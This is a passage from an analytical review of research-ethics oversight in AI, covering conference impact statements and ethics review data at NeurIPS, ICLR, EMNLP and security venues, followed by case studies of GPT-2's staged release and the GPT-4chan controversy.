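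Only 26 of the 231 statements proposed a way to reduce the harm, and only five described something the authors had already done. One of the five groups was concerned about the energy needed to train transformers, the type of network used in most language models, and had developed an approximation that needed less computation.

### The box-ticking objection in 2025

Prunkl and colleagues warned that authors would treat ethics as a form to fill in. One respondent to the 2020 survey similarly predicted that statements would become "pro forma with time" as authors borrowed from earlier papers. By 2025 much better evidence was available, because a leading NLP conference, Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), published the completed checklists of its accepted papers. Its Responsible NLP Checklist drew partly on the NeurIPS checklist.

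Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 3,214 of these checklists, 1,809 from the main track. One compulsory question is whether the authors discussed potential risks of their work. Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% of authors dismissed such risks. This figure seems to combine "no" with "not applicable", because they count only 223 "no" answers in the main track, about 12% of the papers there. The 53% therefore includes many authors who thought the question did not concern them. Some may have been right, but most papers on language models raise some question of misuse, bias or privacy.

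Authors who answer "no" to a question are supposed to explain why. Jinnath and Zhao classed 44.9% of these explanations, across all the questions, as inadequate because they were empty or no longer than ten words. They accept that this overstates the problem, since a short answer can be a good one. They also say that one in six authors who answered "no" about risks gave no reason, but that is only about 38 of 223 papers.

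Their evidence of careless answers is more convincing. The form groups its questions under headings, so an author who says that the paper used no data, code or models should not then say that it documents them. In the main track, 281 checklists (15.5%) contained at least one contradiction like this. A confusing form could have caused some of them, but an author who read the answers once before submitting would have noticed most. Some authors also said they had discussed risks but pointed to a section that covered only technical limitations.

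One reply to the objection is that the form is badly designed and the organisers can fix it. Jinnath and Zhao suggest switching off questions that no longer apply, refusing blank explanations and asking reviewers to check the answers about risk more closely. The first two changes would remove the contradictions and blanks but could not make authors think about their answers. The third might, because authors would have to satisfy a reader, as the 2018 proposal intended.

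Hecht and colleagues had already discouraged standard phrases, but argued that even these would improve on papers that hardly ever considered harm. That is true if the phrases are merely empty, but "no negative impacts" is worse than saying nothing if readers take it as the result of a real assessment, because it gives them the false reassurance that Prunkl and colleagues feared. A reviewer could guard against this by asking authors who claim to have found no harm to say where they looked.

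### Effects on papers, rules and research

The statements kept almost no papers out of the conference, because NeurIPS had promised not to reject papers over them. The few ethical rejections of 2020 came through the separate ethics review, though a worrying statement could have prompted a reviewer to flag the paper. The statements also did not keep any work out of circulation, and were not designed to. A frank statement may point a reader towards a misuse, although most of the misuses that authors named, such as fake news and surveillance, were already common knowledge.

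The main effect was on conference rules. The compulsory section lasted one year, but the checklist that replaced it, which NeurIPS still uses, includes a question about harm, and EMNLP asks every author a similar one. Some of this would probably have happened without the 2018 proposal. NeurIPS had introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and the US National Science Foundation already asked grant applicants about broader impacts. Hecht and colleagues had more influence on the requirement that authors discuss harms as well as benefits, since funders mostly asked about benefits.

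There is almost no evidence that the requirement led authors to change their projects. Nanayakkara and colleagues noted that the 2020 authors described consequences as an afterthought to completed work. The five groups in 2021 that had already acted on a harm are weak evidence, because they may have acted for other reasons and only used the statement to mention it. A more efficient way to train a transformer, for example, saves money as well as energy, so its inventors would probably have wanted it anyway.

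Nobody has shown a change in which topics researchers study either. The research on statements and checklists measures what researchers write, and a group can write a thoughtful paragraph about surveillance every year while it continues to build tracking software. A study of published statements would also miss the clearest successes, because a researcher who drops a project after thinking about its consequences publishes no statement.

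Defenders of the requirement say it needs time. Ashurst and colleagues thought one year was too short to judge it, since good examples, guidance and incentives take longer to develop. Nanayakkara and colleagues also wrote that it was too early to look for changes in research, and suggested interviews and comparing one year's statements with the next year's work. This defence was fair in 2021 but is weaker now, partly because NeurIPS ended the compulsory section after a single year, so any slow effect since then has to come from a checklist that asks for less.

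The defence also leads to a prediction that researchers could now test. Students who began doctorates in 2020 have met questions about harm throughout their training, and many are now choosing their own projects. If the questions encouraged reflection, these students should be able to name projects that they redesigned or abandoned because of it, and more such projects than researchers of the same age in a neighbouring field whose conferences never asked about harm.

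## Ethics review at machine-learning conferences, and what authors do after a flag

In 2020 NeurIPS promised not to reject papers over their impact statements, but that year it also set up a separate ethics review that could lead to a paper's rejection. ICLR and several other AI conferences now have similar reviews. Ethics flags, which start the review, have become common. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, counted 107 flagged submissions at ICLR in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026.

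### From a flag to a decision

Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, describe how the procedure worked that year:

1. A reviewer with a concern ticked a box on the review form and chose the expertise the paper needed, such as privacy, discrimination or law. Area chairs could flag papers too.
2. An algorithm assigned each flagged paper to two of the 105 ethics reviewers, many of whom came from outside machine learning. Each had four or five papers on average.
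3. The ethics reviewers recorded whether they saw an ethical issue and whether the authors had acknowledged it, and they suggested changes.
4. The authors and the technical reviewers could reply. Authors answered 140 of the 452 ethics reviews, or 31%.
5. If the issue was serious, the ethics chairs and program chairs took over the case.
6. The chairs accepted the paper, accepted it on condition that the authors made certain changes, or rejected it.

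Most cases never reached the fifth step. The ethics reviewers often asked only for a fuller discussion of risks or limitations, and in other cases for new experiments, a different dataset or limits on who could get the code. Common concerns were face and voice recognition, realistic fake images, poor treatment of crowdworkers, and attacks on working systems that the authors had not properly reported to the operators.

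Outsiders see little of this process. In 2024 NeurIPS told its ethics reviewers that it would publish their reviews only if the authors agreed, although it publishes technical reviews. This policy protects authors from public attack over concerns that may be unfounded, but it also means that researchers planning similar projects can rarely learn what ethics reviewers objected to in earlier ones.

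### Whether NeurIPS could reject a paper on ethical grounds in 2020

The promise about impact statements seems to contradict that year's call for papers. Ofer (2020) noted in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers* that the call allowed papers to be rejected on ethical grounds regardless of their scientific quality. Michael Littman, speaking for the conference in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), went further, saying that a flagged paper could be accepted only if the ethics reviewers also assessed it positively.

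The review form resolves the contradiction because it treated the statement and the research separately. Under NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), reviewers answered one question about whether the authors had adequately discussed the broader impact of their work, and another about whether the work itself raised ethical concerns, for instance because it reinforced unfair bias or had injury as its main purpose. Reviewers had to keep their score independent of the second answer. If the area chair shared the concern, the paper went to specialists. A paper could therefore be rejected for harmful methods, data or applications, but not for an inadequate statement.

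According to the program chairs' account, quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), 22 ethics reviewers looked only at the 13 flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. The chairs rejected four and accepted seven on conditions, such as a clearer discussion of risks or the removal of a problematic dataset.

These four rejections are better evidence than most outcomes in earlier cases, because the papers had strong technical reviews and would probably have been accepted otherwise. The review therefore worked at the first level of effect, keeping a paper out of the venue. It is unknown whether the papers appeared elsewhere, because NeurIPS did not name them.

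In the post on Computational Complexity, a blog about theoretical computer science, the writer accepted that the chairs might have had good reasons but warned of "a fine line to rejecting papers because you don't like the outcome". The worry was reasonable, because authors had little way of knowing the standard. Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* that before those guidelines there was no public guidance on which practices or outcomes the reviewers would consider.

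### The NeurIPS record from 2020 to 2026

The conference's chairs have published figures for four years:

| Year | Submissions | Flagged | Outcomes the chairs reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | No figure | 13 reviewed: 7 accepted on conditions, 4 rejected |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 8 accepted on conditions, 1 rejected |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 (4.4%) | 4 dataset papers recommended for rejection or conditions |
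| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | None |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 include a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, which began in 2021. Reviewers flagged ten papers in that track that year, and the chairs rejected one of them partly for ethical reasons.

Ethical rejections became much rarer after the first year. In 2021 NeurIPS accepted 16% of its flagged papers, or about 42, and rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds. That was about one in 43 of the flagged papers that were otherwise good enough, compared with four in 13 in 2020. Part of the difference is that area chairs in 2020 had to agree with a flag before it led to a review, which probably left only the more serious cases. The organisers had also changed their aims. Bengio and colleagues wrote that they wanted to prompt reflection and not to "police submissions", and they sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers,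 even if it had no chance of acceptance. They rejected the one paper because its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions.

*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) gives slightly different totals for 2022, with 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the datasets track. The later figures in the table come from NeurIPS (2023), whose chairs called them preliminary. The flag rate is 4.6% by the 2022 paper's count and 4.4% by the later one.

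In 2022, 115 of the 419 flags in the main track did not specify a concern, and when the ethics chairs read those papers they found no apparent issue in 103. The flagged dataset papers had more real problems. Ethics reviewers confirmed issues in 31 of the 81, and the chairs rated 25 of those serious and four severe. The chairs recommended rejecting the four or accepting them only on conditions, but left the decision to the track's own chairs. Luccioni and colleagues also reported that participants were still asking whether ethical problems alone could justify rejecting a sound paper, two years after NeurIPS had rejected papers on those grounds.

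The 2023 chairs took the fall in the flag rate, from 4.37% to 3.77%, as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. But they had also changed the form to require main-track reviewers to name at least one area of concern when flagging a paper. In 2022, 80 of the 362 main-track flags had named none. Excluding those, the main-track rate rose from 2.7% in 2022 to 3.2% in 2023. The datasets track supports the chairs' view better, since its rate fell from 25% to 11%. But submissions to that track more than doubled, and the additional papers may have used less sensitive data.

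NeurIPS has since grown much larger. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions to the main track but does not give the number of ethics flags. At the 2023 rate, about 690 of these submissions would have been flagged. The ethics chairs of a leading conference on language technology wrote in ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) that they had struggled to predict how many papers would need review, and asked for conferences to share statistics from several years.

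Ethics reviewers have less power under the 2026 rule than under the one Littman described. NeurIPS (2026) calls the main reviews the "sole decision-making process" for accepting or rejecting papers. The program committee may still reject a paper on ethical grounds, but only for a gross violation of the conference's code of ethics. In past cases of this kind, NeurIPS gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. A flagged paper needed a positive ethics assessment to be accepted in 2020, but in 2026 a paper with a negative one can still be accepted unless the violation is gross.

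### How often two committees flag the same paper

Ethics review depends on reviewers flagging the right papers, and NeurIPS tested whether they do in 2021. The program chairs secretly sent a random tenth of submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, analysed the 882 of these papers still under review when the first reviews went out. One committee flagged 23 for ethics and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

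If each committee had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would be 882 × (23/882) × (22/882), or about 0.6 papers. The actual overlap was three, and chance alone would produce three or more only about 2% of the time, so the flags do reflect something in the papers. But a paper flagged by one committee had only about a one in eight chance (3 of 23, or 13%) of being flagged by another. With so few papers, the true chance could plausibly be anything from about 5% to 32%.

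Compared with chance, the two committees were more consistent in judging scientific quality than in flagging ethics concerns. They disagreed about acceptance on 23% of the papers, about a third less than the 35% expected from random choices at the same acceptance rate. They disagreed about ethics flags on 39 papers, only 11% less than the roughly 44 expected by chance.

Almost every paper had at least three reviewers, yet 97% of the flagged papers were flagged by only one. Bengio and colleagues blame this on uncertainty over what to flag. Some reviewers flagged papers they disliked for other reasons, such as badly presented results. Others reported plagiarism, which the form wrongly listed as a matter for ethics review. Reviewers also missed papers they should have flagged. Late in the process, the chairs searched for key terms and found unflagged submissions that used withdrawn datasets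 or generated faces and voices.

The specialists agreed with each other more often. Two ethics reviewers assessed each of 202 flagged papers. Both found no issue in about 35%, both found one in 39%, and they split on the remaining 26%. They agreed on about three-quarters of the papers, compared with half if they had guessed at the same rates. The weakest step is therefore the first, when a busy technical reviewer decides whether to flag a paper. Bengio and colleagues recommended better guidance and an automatic search of all submissions early in the process.

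At the 2021 meeting of NAACL, a North American conference on language technology, reviewers flagged 156 papers for ethics review across three tracks, including 143 of the 1,797 in the main track. The two ethics chairs asked reviewers to justify or remove any flag that had no explanation, which helped cut the number of flagged papers to 113 (NAACL, 2021). A committee of 38 people from 22 countries then reviewed those papers, and no member judged a paper from their own country.

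Thirty of the 113 papers still had a realistic chance of acceptance. The ethics chairs recommended accepting 11 as they were and 15 on conditions, and rejecting four on ethical grounds. The organisers did not know whether other reviewers would have rejected those four anyway, so this is weaker evidence of an effect than the four rejections at NeurIPS in 2020. However, authors who had not met their conditions by the final deadline lost their place in the programme.

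### What authors changed after leaving ICLR

Papers are usually hard to trace after a conference rejects them. ICLR is an exception among the large machine-learning conferences because it publishes every submission and its reviews. Nishi and colleagues used these records to study whether an ethics flag changes the research. They collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with an ethics flag. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

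Nishi and colleagues searched an index of scholarly publications for later versions of the 1,857 papers. Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or list of co-authors, so the search combined several clues and produced 6,618 candidates. The team narrowed these to 601 likely matches, read each pair and kept 446 that were clearly the same project. They then found the part of each paper that had prompted the flag, compared it with the later version and sorted the papers by what had changed:

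| Change related to the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both methods and procedures | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

Only 76 papers, or 17%, changed their methods or procedures. Methods included the data, models and experiments, while procedures included consent, oversight and access to data. Some of these authors added safety tests, removed information that identified people or sought approval from a review board. Revised claims, new limitations and longer discussions of harm counted as changes of wording.

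The team read the complete review histories of 25 cases to learn the reasons. In most cases, a single reviewer raised the ethical concern while the others discussed technical matters. Authors often answered the concern at length and conceded part of it while the reviewers could still raise their scores, but they left these concessions out of the later version of the paper. Several authors argued that the reviewer had misunderstood the conventions of their field.

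The team also invited 25 authors to interviews, and three accepted. The first described the resubmission as "mostly similar", with another table and more measurements, and thought reviews mainly serve to filter papers. The second agreed that several concerns were "fair points" but saw the main criticism as a matter of presentation. This author's group cut the disputed part, rewrote the introduction and recruited 5,000 people to relabel the data. The third rewrote the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results almost unchanged, and compared reviewing to a "coin flip".

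### How much the resubmissions prove

Nishi and colleagues conclude that authors change what they publish more readily than what they study. Their figures describe the 446 traced papers well, but the conclusion covers all flagged authors, and the other 1,411 rejected or withdrawn papers have no traced resubmission. The team acknowledges that some of those projects may have ended because of the flag. Getting an author to abandon a harmful project is the review's greatest success, but the study can't detect it because there is no later version to trace.

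The share of projects that changed because of a flag depends heavily on the untraced papers. If none of their authors changed course, the share is at most 4% (76 of 1,857). If all of them did, it would be 80%. Neither extreme is believable, but if even one in 20 of the untraced projects ended because of an ethical concern, that would add about 70 cases and nearly double the number of projects that changed.

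Most of the 1,411 probably have more ordinary explanations. Low scores discourage authors, doctoral students finish their degrees, and some later versions will have changed too much for the search to find. Also, the 1,100 submissions flagged in 2026 make up 44% of all the flagged papers, and their authors had less than a year to publish a new version before the study appeared.

The lack of a comparison group, by contrast, could make flags seem more effective than they are. Authors often revise rejected papers, and some would have added a safety test or sought ethics approval without a flag. The second interviewee's group, for instance, collected thousands of new labels after what the author regarded as criticism of presentation. To measure the effect of a flag, researchers would need to apply the same method to similar unflagged papers that ICLR rejected. If 10% of those also gained safeguards,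 the flag would account for only about 31 of the 76 changes.

The 217 papers with no visible change are also hard to interpret, because some flags are wrong. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers found no issue in about 35% of the flagged papers they assessed together. If the same were true of the 446 ICLR papers, about 156 would have needed no change, and the 76 papers would be 26% of the rest. In six of the 25 review histories, the authors were following the practice in question before the flag.

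A change of wording can also be what the reviewer wanted, since many ethics reviewers at NeurIPS asked only for a better discussion of the risks. Nishi and colleagues accept that such revisions can improve a paper, but count them as a failure to change the research. That is the right measure of the fourth level of effect, the effect on the authors' project, but it is too strict for judging whether authors did what the reviewer asked.

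The interviews are weak evidence, because three people out of 25 cannot represent authors in general, and those with a grievance against reviewers may have been keener to talk. But all three described the behaviour that the paper comparisons show, which makes the explanation for the comparisons more likely to be right.

Even allowing for all these objections, authors who continue a flagged project usually don't change its methods. The NeurIPS experiment suggests why this is sensible from their point of view. If the next conference has only a one in eight chance of flagging the same paper, an author who changes nothing will probably never hear of the problem again.

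To close this gap, Nishi and colleagues propose requiring authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, that an earlier one flagged the paper, and whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then review the paper afresh, without telling the technical reviewers. NeurIPS (2020) set a precedent by requiring authors to declare earlier rejections, summarise the reasons and describe what they had changed. Area chairs saw these declarations and could pass them on to reviewers.

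If conferences asked authors about earlier ethics flags, a mistaken flag would follow a paper from one conference to the next. That is a serious drawback when perhaps a third of flags are unfounded, but an author could mark the flag as disputed, and the paper's technical reviewers would not see it. The policy would work only if conferences adopted it together, because authors could otherwise submit to one that did not ask.

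### Stricter rules at computer-security conferences

Computer security researchers attack systems to find their weaknesses, so they have had to deal with harmful experiments for longer than most machine-learning researchers. In 2021 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted a paper whose authors had deliberately sent flawed code to the developers of Linux, the open-source operating system, to see whether they would accept it. The developers had not agreed to take part and objected strongly. The authors' university review board had decided that the work was not research on people, but the authors withdrew the paper.

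In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Dralle and Mrowczynski (2026) studied how the four leading security conferences responded, reading 99 calls for papers and interviewing 20 researchers, half of them senior. Two of the conferences, the IEEE symposium and USENIX Security, set up research ethics committees in 2022, and a third did so later. Many interviewees connected the committees with the Linux affair, though one senior researcher thought the affair had only sped up a change that was coming anyway.

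The ethics committees at security conferences have no more formal power than the ethics reviewers at NeurIPS. They question the authors and make a recommendation, and the program chairs decide. The main difference is the burden of proof. These conferences reserve the right to reject a paper if its authors have not shown that they dealt properly with ethical and legal concerns, while at NeurIPS in 2026 the program committee has to find a gross violation to reject one.

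In 2025, USENIX Security required an ethics section in every paper and allowed an extra page for it. Hantke and colleagues report that the rejection rate in the first submission cycle was over 20%, primarily because papers lacked the section. In 2020, NeurIPS did not reject papers at submission for lacking an impact statement.

The new section was a change for most authors. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, read all 1,154 papers that the four conferences published in 2024, before the rule, and found that 839 did not discuss ethics. Many of these were theoretical or proposed better designs, and did not report studying people or live systems. Of the 116 papers that involved human participants, 102 discussed ethics.

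It is less clear whether a compulsory ethics section makes researchers think about ethics. One of the 20 people Hantke and colleagues interviewed had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security than for any other conference. But two junior researchers admitted to copying text from other papers or using a language model to write the section, and a program chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". The sample is too small to show which reaction is typical. Still, the copying suggests that real penalties can more easily get researchers to include the section than to reflect on ethics, much as happened with the checklists at EMNLP.

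Security conferences also have an advantage that is hard to transfer, because many of their ethical questions concern conduct that reviewers can check, such as whether researchers told a company about a flaw before publishing it. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found that 257 of the 1,154 papers mentioned such disclosure. Authors who forgot to tell the company can often still do so while the paper is under review. Critics of face recognition object to what others will do with the software years later, which authors cannot fix by notifying someone.

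One interviewee had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds by one leading security conference appear at another. Two others were unconcerned about papers moving to lesser venues, because such papers have "basically no impact" and do little for a career. Their reasoning holds when the harm comes from the legitimacy a venue gives the work, but not when it comes from the information itself.

Some conferences have accepted a controversial paper and printed a statement about its ethics on the first page. Supporters said the statement shows other researchers how the committee reached its decision and warns them not to do similar work. Critics replied that the practice sets a bad precedent and that people often read the preprint, which does not carry the statement.

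### Review before the research begins

All these reviews come after the experiment is over, and several of the 24 security researchers whom Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed complained that harm may already have happened by then. Many supported a permanent body that could advise on studies at the design stage, though nobody knew who would pay for or staff it. Two senior researchers in the study by Hantke and colleagues said that such a service had existed but closed, partly because few people used it. The projects that needed it most may also have been those whose authors had not noticed an ethical problem.

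A funder can avoid this difficulty by making early review compulsory. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review considers proposals before the researchers receive funding, when they can still choose different data or drop part of the plan. Applicants have a strong reason to answer the reviewers, while a rejected author at ICLR has almost none. Luccioni and colleagues wrote that Stanford, Microsoft and DeepMind had said the NeurIPS process helped prompt their own reviews. If so, this influence may matter more than the few papers the conference rejected, though the claim comes from the people who ran the process.

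The British nanoscience applicants also faced early questions, but they had to think of the risks themselves. An early review adds people to look for what the applicants have missed. Nishi and colleagues propose that conferences do this by requiring a short ethics submission before authors can send in a full paper. This would suit a project planned a year ahead, but many machine-learning papers take only a few months, and researchers would probably submit the form when their experiments were nearly done.

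There is some evidence that researchers who think about ethics early enough drop some projects before there is a paper to flag. Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed several researchers who had decided against studies because they could find no ethical way to run them. One had wanted to reproduce sophisticated cyberattacks but could not see how to do it on a university network. Another had quickly rejected proposals to deceive cybercriminals. The interviewees had all agreed to talk about ethics, and most credited their own judgement, their colleagues or their former supervisors more than any conference rule.

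## Three disputes over text-generating models: GPT-2, GPT-4chan and the Zurich Reddit study

Conference ethics reviewers can judge only what authors submit. Three disputes over language models, AI systems that generate text, concerned releases and experiments that no conference controlled. In 2019 OpenAI held back its own model, GPT-2. In 2022 the website hosting GPT-4chan, a model trained on hate speech, cut off access to it. In 2025 the University of Zurich said the results of a secret experiment on Reddit users would not be published.

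### GPT-2 and its release in stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, and learned to predict the next word by training on eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for several paragraphs. On familiar topics about half its attempts were reasonable, but it also made errors, such as describing fires burning under water.

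OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce false news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others online. It published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. OpenAI admitted that other groups could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give researchers time to discuss what such systems might do.

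*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. A version with 355 million parameters came out in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Four universities and institutes got earlier access to study it, under a legal agreement that ruled out commercial use.

### The objections to withholding it

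Most campaigns against harmful AI work ask for it to be held back, but in the GPT-2 dispute researchers complained that OpenAI had held back too much. They mostly did so in separate posts and interviews. MIT Technology Review reported that some dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt, while others thought it a sensible precaution. A former OpenAI intern discussed the same accusation of hype in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the machine-learning site fast.ai, made a case for release and pointed out that OpenAI did not claim to be sure of the danger.

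Other critics argued that secrecy would not work. Aaron Gokaslan, a master's student at Brown University who helped reproduce the model, compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the usual delay of about one month for software flaws. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first said that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he acknowledged the dangers but argued that researchers needed access to the models to guard against them.

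On the other side, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on the grounds that fake media had never been easier to produce and people had never relied more on social media for the truth.

OpenAI's own monitoring gives some support to the complaint about hype. The company watched forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, and found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues attribute this talk to press coverage of the announcement. This was a mild example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because the talk had declined by mid-May and the people involved showed little technical skill.

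### The replications

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, but nobody had publicly released a full-size model. Several groups had chosen to wait. The company Hugging Face kept its large version private, and AI21 Labs released only a small one. The makers of Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that others could study it, at first shared their largest version only with researchers who asked. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

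Gokaslan and his fellow student Vanya Cohen did publish their model, partly to show how easily someone could make one. It appeared between OpenAI's August report and its November release, so OpenAI's decision kept a comparable model from the public for between six and nine months. By November other groups had released larger models, but OpenAI still finished its staged release to give the field a complete example of one.

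These groups held back without signing anything or agreeing on a rule, so their restraint was not strictly collective action. It had some of the same effect, but it ended when one group disagreed. A formal agreement would probably not have bound the Brown students either, since they thought the restraint was pointless.

### What OpenAI said it learned

In a test by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI later reported credibility scores out of ten of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. It gave the small gain from the last doubling in size, 0.19, as a reason to release the full model.

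OpenAI's best detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for use without human judgement or other evidence. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day, 10,000 of them machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so people would have written about five in six of the flagged posts. At 99.9% accuracy it would wrongly flag only 990, which is why OpenAI thought a working system would need to be at least that accurate.

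Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, another OpenAI partner, trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism, showing that extremists could adapt the model. OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2, but conceded that it could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. It knew that several governments had experimented with such models.

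Either OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model prevented misuse, or few people wanted to misuse it. The second explanation is more likely, because from August anybody could download a version that readers found almost as convincing as the full one, and by November OpenAI had seen no sign that anyone had used it to cause harm.

### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, both then at Oxford, thought that OpenAI and its critics were relying too heavily on ideas from computer security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* they ask whether publishing a piece of research will prevent more misuse than it causes, and list the factors that decide the answer.

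How much a publication helps attackers depends partly on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from one another. A government with its own AI researchers could probably have built GPT-2, but most spammers could not. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should consider all possible attackers, and not conclude that secrecy is useless just because the most capable would succeed without help.

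Researchers often add that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a reason to publish, because every group could make the same argument. They advise researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. But a laboratory that holds back while others publish gives up the credit and prevents nothing. Others do not always publish, though, and several groups with copies of GPT-2 did wait.

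The other factor is whether attackers can use what they read. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". A new idea is most useful to strong research groups, code to weaker programmers, and a trained model to people who cannot pay for the training. OpenAI published the idea and withheld the rest, so its delay mainly affected attackers with few skills or little money. Solaiman and colleagues reached the same conclusion. But OpenAI had watched these people on forums and found them doing very little.

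Defenders also gain less from a publication if they would have learned the same thing anyway or cannot use it. Large platforms such as Facebook employ many AI researchers and could have worked out for themselves that machines would soon write convincing posts. Publishing can also warn people about a misuse, but the warning adds little when the misuse is already obvious, as it was with fake text.

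The value of disclosure also depends on how many more people will work on a defence once they know about the problem. GPT-2 did well here because it prompted research on detection at several universities. Some of that research needed the model's output, and in May OpenAI supplied about 250,000 samples from each version. This helped defenders without giving attackers the larger models, and it is the kind of release that Shevlane and Dafoe recommend.

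The next question is whether a good defence exists. Programmers can usually fix a software flaw within weeks. At the other extreme, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons. Misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits, which a patch cannot fix. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to pose as a chief executive on the telephone, and companies cannot tell their staff to stop recognising people by their voices. Detectors help only partly. When Grover's makers used a detector to filter the model's articles, they found that the ones that got through were harder to detect afterwards.

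A defence must also reach the people who need it. A website can change its code for all its users in a day. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Fake text is similarly hard to defend against, because millions of readers would each have to become more suspicious, and they might then distrust true reports as well.

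Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused will make people less secure in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the general benefits of open science, which could still outweigh this harm. For GPT-2, most of their factors favour withholding the trained model for a while, because generated text was hard to detect and readers can't be protected with an update the way software can. The factors also explain why withholding it achieved little, since the most likely attackers either could build their own model or weren't trying to use one.

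### From one company's experiment to recommendations

OpenAI wanted the field to make release decisions together. Solaiman and colleagues recommended common ways of weighing the risks of a release, better arrangements for sharing unreleased models with outside researchers, and regular contact between laboratories. OpenAI had struggled even to find out who else was building a similar model.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and advocacy groups, took up the GPT-2 dispute. It had co-hosted a discussion with OpenAI in spring 2019, and the two began a joint project on publication norms that June. Salesforce was already trying out a process based on the project when it published its own language model. The project led to six recommendations in 2021, under which authors would disclose more about the possible consequences of their work, research managers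 would review those consequences earlier and commend colleagues who identify them, and conferences and journals would consider them in peer review.

This advice is close to what NeurIPS was already doing and has the same weakness, because it gives people more guidance on considering harm than on when to withhold a model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) made a firmer proposal, in which a neutral "staged release board" would decide who gets early access to a model. The maker could then not favour friendly testers, and testers who found faults would not fear losing access.

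Later developers have copied staged release with mixed results. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, but somebody leaked the trained model 12 days later. Such a delay lasts only while everyone with a copy keeps it private.

### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, trained a model on more than three million discussion threads from /pol/, a board on the anonymous website 4chan known for racist and violent posts. He started from GPT-J, a free language model, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*. In 2022 he had the new model, GPT-4chan, write more than 30,000 posts on the same board without disclosing that a machine wrote them. He also put the model on Hugging Face, by then the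 main site for sharing AI models. Annette Vee, a scholar of English, notes in *Automated Trolling* that anybody with a little technical knowledge could download it and produce more of the same language.

Critics complained at once, and Hugging Face acted within days. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, announced on 7 June that the company had rushed out a first version of a gate to control who could get the model. Fortune (2022) reported that the company shut off access after more than 1,000 downloads. Delangue called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said the company would probably have tried to talk Kilcher out of it if he had asked.

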